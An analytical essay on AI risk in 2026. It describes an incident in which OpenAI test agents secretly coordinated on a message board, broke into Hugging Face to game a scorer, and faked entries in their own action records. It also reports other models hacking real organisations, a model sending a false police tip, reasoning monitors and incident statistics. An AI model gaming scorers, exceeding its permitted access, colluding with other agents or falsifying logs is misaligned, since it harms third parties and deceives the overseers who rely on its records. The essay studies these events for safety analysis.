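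OpenAI had earlier chances to notice, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May, and an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the shared service. Security staff closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of that response did not know what the agents had been using it for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July there was a new board.

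### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI names the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, by looking for records of other runs, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

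OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the flags the agents already had would have earned a passing score without the break-in.

METR also found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the group information. These motives are inferred from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

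Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described the incident similarly from the victim's side. He said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and fairly cautiously. The absence of malice is only partly reassuring. If an agent's aim has nothing to do with the victim, that aim also gives it no reason to avoid harming the victim, and this agent might have done something worse if it had faced a different obstacle.

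The attempts at concealment are more worrying. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents always said they meant to trick the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators read the same records, so a convincing fake would mislead them too.

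METR's conclusions are somewhat uncertain. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding too readily with the attackers, and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanations of that come from OpenAI alone. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wants AI companies to give investigators the same access and independence that US transport accident investigators have.

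### Configuration errors and model behaviour

Other companies soon found break-ins by their own models. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. It disclosed a fourth incident by September. The table draws on Hindustan Times for Anthropic's cases and on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* for the other two companies.

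| Model | Circumstances | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Security test mistakenly connected to the internet | Entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same mistake | Attacked a real business with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic research model | Same mistake | Compromised unrelated accounts, then backed off |
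| Claude Mythos 5 | Same mistake | Uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed |
| Meta's Muse | "Misconfiguration" in a test by the security company Irregular | Hacked another company |
| Google's Gemini | Test of its hacking ability | Broke into three companies, by guessing passwords at one and finding exposed credentials for two |

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics attribute many of these events mainly to poor security at the companies. One way to judge this is to ask whether the model's conduct would still have been objectionable if the test had been set up as the testers believed it was.

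Opus 4.7's behavior would mostly have been acceptable in a sealed test. It was told to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with a similar name. The OpenAI agents were told to use only the specified weakness, so they would have been cheating even in a sealed test, although nobody outside it would have been harmed. Fixing the configuration would have prevented the harm in both cases, but the OpenAI agents would still have had a known habit of breaking the rules.

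Both kinds of cause can contribute to the same incident. In the toy model of hazard, an AI system's behaviour largely determines how often dangerous events occur, and the configuration largely determines how many of them get past every safeguard. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym after the incident with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests at the time of the incident. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

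These figures probably make the problem look easier than it is. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a monitor will do well on the kind of case its designers have just studied. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't remove the danger at this scale. As a rough estimate, it would cut the 700 attackers to seven. Those seven would have had far less help, but one agent is enough to find a way in.

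AI systems can cause harm without breaking into anything. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had been using the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site and had a form for tips. The site marked the message as spam. The case shows a risk of letting a model practise on the live internet. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the case does not support the idea that harm requires great capability.

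Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the incidents disclosed by the four companies since July have had no significant consequences. This matters because the premise concerns how much harm AI does as well as how surprising its behaviour is.

### Are these normal accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

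A system is complex in Perrow's sense when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled when one event quickly forces the next, which leaves little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee most of the ways it could fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine into a failure that nobody understands until it is too late. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

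The Hugging Face incident was certainly complex. A service for installing software connected thousands of supposedly separate tests, and the people who repaired it after the crash did not know that it was carrying messages. It is harder to judge how tightly coupled the system was. Events moved fast on 11 July. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face in the early morning, and by the afternoon another was running its own code there. But an OpenAI team had first seen agents using a message board six weeks earlier. OpenAI could also have stopped the tests at any time without making matters worse, whereas the operators of a reactor have to keep cooling the fuel after they shut it down.

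AI agents also differ from the machinery Perrow studied in a way that makes his theory too optimistic about AI. In that machinery, faults coincide by chance, so a disaster that requires several rare ones may take decades to happen. AI agents, however, look for weaknesses and combine them. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in the system that confines it. The chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 percent. If the agents can communicate, all of them may soon know about it.

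In another respect it is too pessimistic. Perrow thought that most accidents, even in dangerous industries, start with the failure of a component, and he meant his theory only for accidents that such a failure could not explain. Most of the 2026 break-ins look like simple failures, since somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake. Even the Hugging Face attack might not have happened if OpenAI had been running monitors it already owned, which is a reason to blame the organisation before blaming complexity.

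Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organisations that ran complex, fast-moving systems for years with very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, treated small anomalies as warnings, and could halt operations without waiting for a senior officer. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But carrier crews refined their habits over decades on equipment that changed slowly. An AI company may replace its most capable model several times a year, and the new model may fail in ways that the old one did not.

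### What incident counts can show

Reported AI incidents rose 55 percent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The count would rise if people used AI more often, if each use were more likely to lead to an incident, or if a larger share of incidents became public.

If the use of AI doubled between the two years and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22 percent, but if use grew by only 20 percent, they rose by 29 percent. Better reporting could also explain almost all of the apparent increase. If 10 percent of incidents became public in 2024 and 15 percent did in 2025, the true number would have risen from 2,330 to about 2,413, or 4 percent.

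Nobody knows what share of incidents is reported, but there are signs that it is small and uneven. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. By contrast, IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold had found 59 public incidents of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the internal episodes may have been harmless.

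Public counts also lag behind events. In Manifold's list, the median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days, which makes the latest months look quieter than they were. Google's break-ins took place in May, but the company disclosed them in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Only 24 percent of the disclosures on the list fully explained the root cause, so outsiders often can't tell a configuration error from a fault in the model.

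Other incidents are discovered only because someone looks for them. Transluce, a research group, tracks AI agents through the evidence they leave on the public internet and publishes its findings in *Incident Investigations*. In September it reported failed attempts in May and June to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. It suspected OpenAI's agents but was not confident enough to attribute the attempts to them. More investigators would find more incidents even if the agents' behavior did not change.

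Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. That is about 340 in total, nearly as many as the AI Index counted in all of 2025. The August peak also followed the news about Hugging Face, when many more people were watching for such events.

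Counts from tests have the same weakness when the number of attempts is missing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models tried to get results by manipulating people, known as social engineering. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Judging whether Mythos is more likely to do this requires knowing how many runs each model had and on which tasks.

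Investigations from inside the companies can uncover more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the agents they run internally. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in that report. This is good evidence that the problem is not limited to one company, though a single survey can't establish a trend. METR's November report on Anthropic, which Associated Press coverage attributed to an "independent monitoring group", doesn't help establish one because it measured the speed of research, not the frequency of incidents.

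METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the logs also recorded how many agents had run and for how long, they could be used to calculate an incident rate for each new model. But a falling rate would not by itself refute the premise that global risk is accelerating. If companies ran three times as many agents and each was half as likely to cause an incident, there would still be 50 percent more incidents.

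## How much does AI help people who intend harm, and how much does it help defenders?

The third premise is that more capable systems increase misuse. Whether they do depends partly on how many people want to do harm and what has been stopping them, and partly on defenders, who can use the same systems. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* identifies cyber attacks and biological weapons as the main near-term dangers, because software can do much of the work, the possible damage is high and the barriers to getting such weapons are falling. Martin based his ratings on his own intuition, but experiments have since tested parts of the argument, as well as AI's use in persuasion.

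### A model of misuse

The expected harm from misuse in a year is the number of people who try, multiplied by the average number of successes per person and the average damage per success. AI can change all three. Expert advice makes up for missing skill, so more attempts succeed. When attacks take less money and effort, people who didn't think them worthwhile before start to try. Automation lets one attacker work on several targets at once. Wider reach, such as a scam that works in any language, means more victims each time. The table shows how each change would affect an invented type of crime.

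| Change | People who try | Successes per person | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0.01 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Skill: success rate doubles | 1,000 | 0.02 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Cost: twice as many people try | 2,000 | 0.01 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Scale: three targets each instead of one | 1,000 | 0.03 | $1 million | $30 million |
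| Reach: half as many victims again | 1,000 | 0.01 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| All four changes | 2,000 | 0.06 | $1.5 million | $180 million |

No single change more than triples the damage, but together the changes multiply it by 18. If better defences then stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, the damage would fall to $18 million, which is still more than before AI.

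In the last row, newcomers are as able as the people who were already trying. In reality they are probably less able, which makes the effect of AI harder to see. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of the original 1,000 people to 2 percent and attracts 2,000 beginners who succeed 0.5 percent of the time. Successes triple, from 10 to 30, but the success rate across all attempts is still 1 percent, so a security team that tracked only this rate would conclude that AI had made no difference.

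Averages are also less useful for weapons that could kill millions than for common crimes. The main concern with such weapons is whether anyone succeeds even once, and there have been too few attempts to estimate the chance of that from past events.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two kinds of hacking test. In narrow tasks, a model has to exploit a particular weakness to retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. In "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks, a model has to carry out a long chain of steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones.

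AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 tests, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a cyber range called The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 completed steps on the range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts.

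AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, using an 80 percent success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend, partly because it ran into the same limit as METR: only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

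The early ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company because nobody was defending them, models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had planted a route for the attack. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

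The price matters as much as the success rate. An attacker could buy about 60 median-cost runs for $10,000, so even a method that worked on a small share of real companies could be worth trying.

However, the test left out some of what protects those companies. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human team was responding to the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that some of the network's protections were off and that AISI acknowledged a misconfiguration. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

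Haigh also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A bank that monitors its systems day and night can take some comfort from the test's lack of defenders, but a small manufacturer with no monitoring can't, because its own network may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models carried out original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before.

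### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed one of the best-documented cases of attackers using AI, a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic found the group using Claude's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and said that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

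AI almost certainly played a part in this campaign, because Anthropic could see what its own model was doing. The 80 to 90 percent figure is less certain. It is Anthropic's estimate, and outsiders could not check it because the company named no victims and published few technical details. Claude made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to verify its results. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers already, so AI mainly helped by letting the same people work on more targets.

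AI's role in the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is much less certain. The department, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected the attack on 26 November 2026 and took some services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence that the attackers had compromised personal information, and payments continued (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

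Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, contrasts this with other official statements that day. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, who was responsible for the attack, or whether AI helped human hackers or carried it out itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence, because hackers were using fast automated tools long before they had AI agents. It is fairest to say that officials suspect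 AI was involved, perhaps for good reasons, but have not published those reasons.

Burnham also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If so, the November count was more than six times the earlier monthly average. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because some of these attackers might have struck anyway with older tools. Investigators may also have become better at recognising the use of AI.

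In these attacks, the NCSC found, according to IBTimes UK, that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In the terms of the model, AI had so far affected cost and scale more than skill. The Zero Energy result suggests that AI could affect skill next, although attackers would first need a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

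Sceptics of the alarm over test results make the fair point, relayed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence that high scores do not immediately lead to damage. It is weaker evidence of what will happen later, when more people know how to use such models and can get versions that don't refuse harmful requests.

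### Biology

In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off.

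In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This is only weak evidence against the third premise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with no effect, a large reduction, or an increase to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

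The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI appeared more helpful on other measures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the comparison group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results suggest that these models gave these participants a modest benefit, and that a very large one is unlikely.

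The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the time horizon that METR measures has more than quadrupled since GPT-5. The trial's models also made mistakes in technical details that newer models may avoid. The study therefore measures the effect of mid-2025 AI and cannot set an upper limit on what people could do with the models of late 2026.

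Higher test scores do not show that the benefit has grown at the same rate. Models already did well on biology tests in 2025, yet access to them made little difference to how many novices finished. Part of the difficulty was practical skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's confidence that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed people with PhDs on its biology questions, but that this knowledge falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

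The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtain materials and set up a laboratory. It did not test trained biologists, who may well be the most dangerous users of AI in biology because they may be better at spotting a model's errors and asking the right follow-up questions.

### Persuasion

AI has a clearer advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000.

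The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. The gap remained after the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Slowing the AI to human speed and limiting it to human-length messages closed the gap. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. It seems to win mainly by producing more arguments, rather than by understanding the other person especially well.

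Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A dishonest user therefore doesn't have to spend time finding facts that support the case.

The political effects faded, however. In the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign got 5 percent of voters to have such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by roughly 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. The larger shift could matter in a close vote if the conversations took place just before it. But the participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get one voter in 20 to do that, and their opponents could also use AI.

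The fading of persuasion matters less to a swindler, who needs a victim's trust only until the money arrives. In the experiment closest to this case, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a real charity after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. The AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. Giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from handing savings to a stranger, so the result does not show that AI would triple the takings from fraud. But together with the low cost of using AI, it is good reason to expect more attempts.

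### How open-weight models shorten the life of safeguards

AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious activity and closing attackers' accounts. These measures work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), run it privately and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Open weights also benefit users, who can keep their data private, and researchers, who can study a model's internal workings.

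A safeguard on a closed model therefore loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Epoch estimates that the best open models generally lag the best closed ones by about four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a lag of four to seven months for hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. A full attempt at a range also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either version of Claude.

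The shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, but on rough figures open models are about as far behind in ability as before. If the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, a model six to ten months behind can complete tasks 42 to 59 percent as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks 36 to 55 percent as long.

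Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag had held, an open model with the same hacking ability would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that the estimate may not apply to a jump as large as Mythos, so defenders may have had longer, though they could not have planned on it.

### Why attack may benefit first and defence later

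In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined whether attackers or defenders gain when both get better tools. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it. They argued that this balance can depend on how much both sides invest, even if they always invest equally. In some kinds of conflict, more investment helps the attacker up to a point and then helps the defender.

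One example is a land invasion. If both countries have tiny armies, the invader is too weak to do much. With somewhat larger armies, the invader can get through gaps in a long border. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

They expected something similar in software, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Defenders repair whatever they find. The chance that attackers find a given flaw and defenders miss it is p(1 − p), so the chance that attackers have at least one way in is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

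| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that attackers have a way in |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 1 percent |

Attackers and defenders are equally good in every row, but the attackers' chances rise steeply and then fall sharply. If AI keeps improving the search for flaws, software might go through a dangerous period and end up safer than before. That possibility is the best reason for long-term optimism about cyber security.

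It depends on defenders searching as hard as attackers, but a small charity will not search as hard as a criminal gang. It also depends on the number of flaws staying fixed, but companies add new code all the time, much of it written by AI. No one knows which row of the table describes the world now, though GPT-6.2 Astra found routes into a network hardened using the NCSC's advice, which suggests that defenders are a long way from the bottom row.

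### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use AI to find security flaws. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how it had frontier models search its own cloud systems for errors. On a much larger scale, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said the scale was representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

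The number shows that a determined company can repair flaws in bulk. It is hard to say how much safer Anthropic is as a result, because the account does not give the severity of the flaws or estimate how many remain. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case, with some of the world's best hacking models, plenty of engineers and full control over its internal systems. A company that had to rely on people to repair 100 flaws a week would need nearly three and a half years to get through 18,000.

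AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but writing the repair is often the quick part. Somebody has to test that it doesn't break anything else, and a hospital may have to wait until it can safely switch a machine off. If the flaw is in a product, every customer has to install the update, and publishing the update shows attackers where to look. Some old equipment can't be updated at all. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, and to take systems they can't repair offline. The British government is far from meeting that standard. In January 2026 it admitted it could not meet its target of securing all government organisations against known weaknesses by 2030.

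Slow repairs remove most of the benefit that defenders get in the later rows of the table. Suppose defenders find flaws but repair only nine in ten of them before attackers can use them. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, attackers have a way in 68 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. Even if both sides found every flaw, the figure would be 65 percent, so past a certain point the money for searching is better spent on faster repairs, or on backups and barriers inside the network that limit the damage from a break-in. Unrepaired flaws in widely used software matter even more, because one can expose many organisations at once.

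### Why defence is harder in biology

Defenders of software can eventually win because they can inspect all the code, practise attacks on a copy, and send one repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. None of this is true of the human body. Nobody can prepare everyone's immune system for every possible virus, so defenders may never reach the stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument where they protect every point of attack.

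Biological defence is also slow once an outbreak has begun. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 11 months later. Governments have since set a goal of cutting this to 100 days. If cases doubled every week, they would still grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Manufacturers would then still have to make enough vaccine for everyone, and people would have to agree to take it. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it can do less to speed up trials and manufacturing or to build public trust.

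Far fewer people try to make biological weapons than try to break into computers, and the attempt requires materials, equipment and practical skill. How the two threats compare therefore depends on the factor in the misuse model. Defenders can learn from cyber attacks because there are many of them and most do limited damage. Biological attacks are extremely rare, but a single success might be a global catastrophe, so society has to rely more on preventing attempts, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

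AI can weaken that protection without giving a novice all the skills of an expert. If it doubled both the number of people who tried and each person's small chance of success, the risk would be four times as large. But nobody knows the starting risk, so the increased risk could be alarming or still close to zero.

### Developing protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a general response called differential technological development, in which societies try to speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, so that the protection arrives first. This doesn't require stopping all progress. A vaccine platform that is ready before a dangerous laboratory technique becomes common could make a large difference, even if both would have been invented eventually.

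Some AI companies already do something like this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an effort costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Mathur reports that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff will not use the model for research on making AI more capable, but they can use it for security and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

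A head start helps defenders most when they can act within it. Fourteen days is long enough to scan an important program for flaws and perhaps repair the worst of them, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Defenders have several more months before open-weight models catch up, but only those who can use the best closed models benefit from the whole period. If a company gives early access to a few large software makers, smaller organisations still have to wait for the repairs.

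Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws for defenders finds the same flaws for attackers, so developing "defensive" hacking ability faster can also give it to criminals sooner. Knowledge of how viruses spread helps people design vaccines but might also help someone design a more contagious virus. In these cases, the order in which people get access may matter more than the order in which technologies are invented, and access is difficult to control once a model's weights are public.

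The idea works better for protections that don't also help attackers, such as reliable backups against cyberattacks and cleaner indoor air against viruses. They are useful even if no attack happens, because backups also help after a hardware failure and air filters reduce the spread of ordinary infections. Their main drawback is that somebody has to pay for them and install them in a very large number of places, and AI research can't speed that up much.

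## How could local failures become global ones?

The fourth premise is that local harms can become global. The AI incidents of 2026 each affected a few organisations. Such failures could add up to a catastrophe only if the same one happened in many places at once, or if a failure in one place caused others elsewhere. AI could make both more likely, because many organisations use the same few models and are giving them more control over systems that already depend on one another.

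### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose ten banks each have a computer system that fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, which works out to about once in 270 quadrillion years. If all ten systems run on one AI model and fail only when it does, they fail together on 1 percent of days, or three or four times a year.

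| Share of each system's failures with a common cause | None | One tenth | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 9.6 percent | 8.7 percent | 1 percent |
| Days when all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The common cause leaves the average number of failures unchanged and reduces the number of days with any failure. Each bank's record is the same in every column, so a regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would see no difference. Even when only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, all ten banks fail together about once every three years.

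A fault in ordinary software has already caused failures around the world. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

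An AI model can give thousands of users the same wrong answer while appearing to work normally. Using models from several companies may not reduce this risk much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, far more often than chance would produce. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

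The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks to companies and public authorities. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the bank's researchers found firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could fail on the same day for the same reason.

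Firms may have good reasons to share a provider anyway. If a large provider's system fails on 0.1 percent of days and a bank's own system fails on 1 percent, switching cuts the bank's failures by 90 percent. But if ten banks all switch, their systems will fail together about once every three years. Each bank benefits from switching, while much of the harm from a simultaneous failure falls on customers who can no longer turn to another bank.

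### Cascades

Failures also spread between systems of different kinds. If each failure causes R further failures on average, the average total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95. Once R reaches 1, the total in this formula grows without limit. A network could therefore grow more connected for years with little visible effect, then become much more dangerous after a small change.

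On 28 April 2025 the voltage on Spain's power grid rose too high, and generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Within seconds most of Spain and Portugal had no power. Card payments failed, trains stopped, and mobile networks dropped out as their backup batteries ran down. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning.

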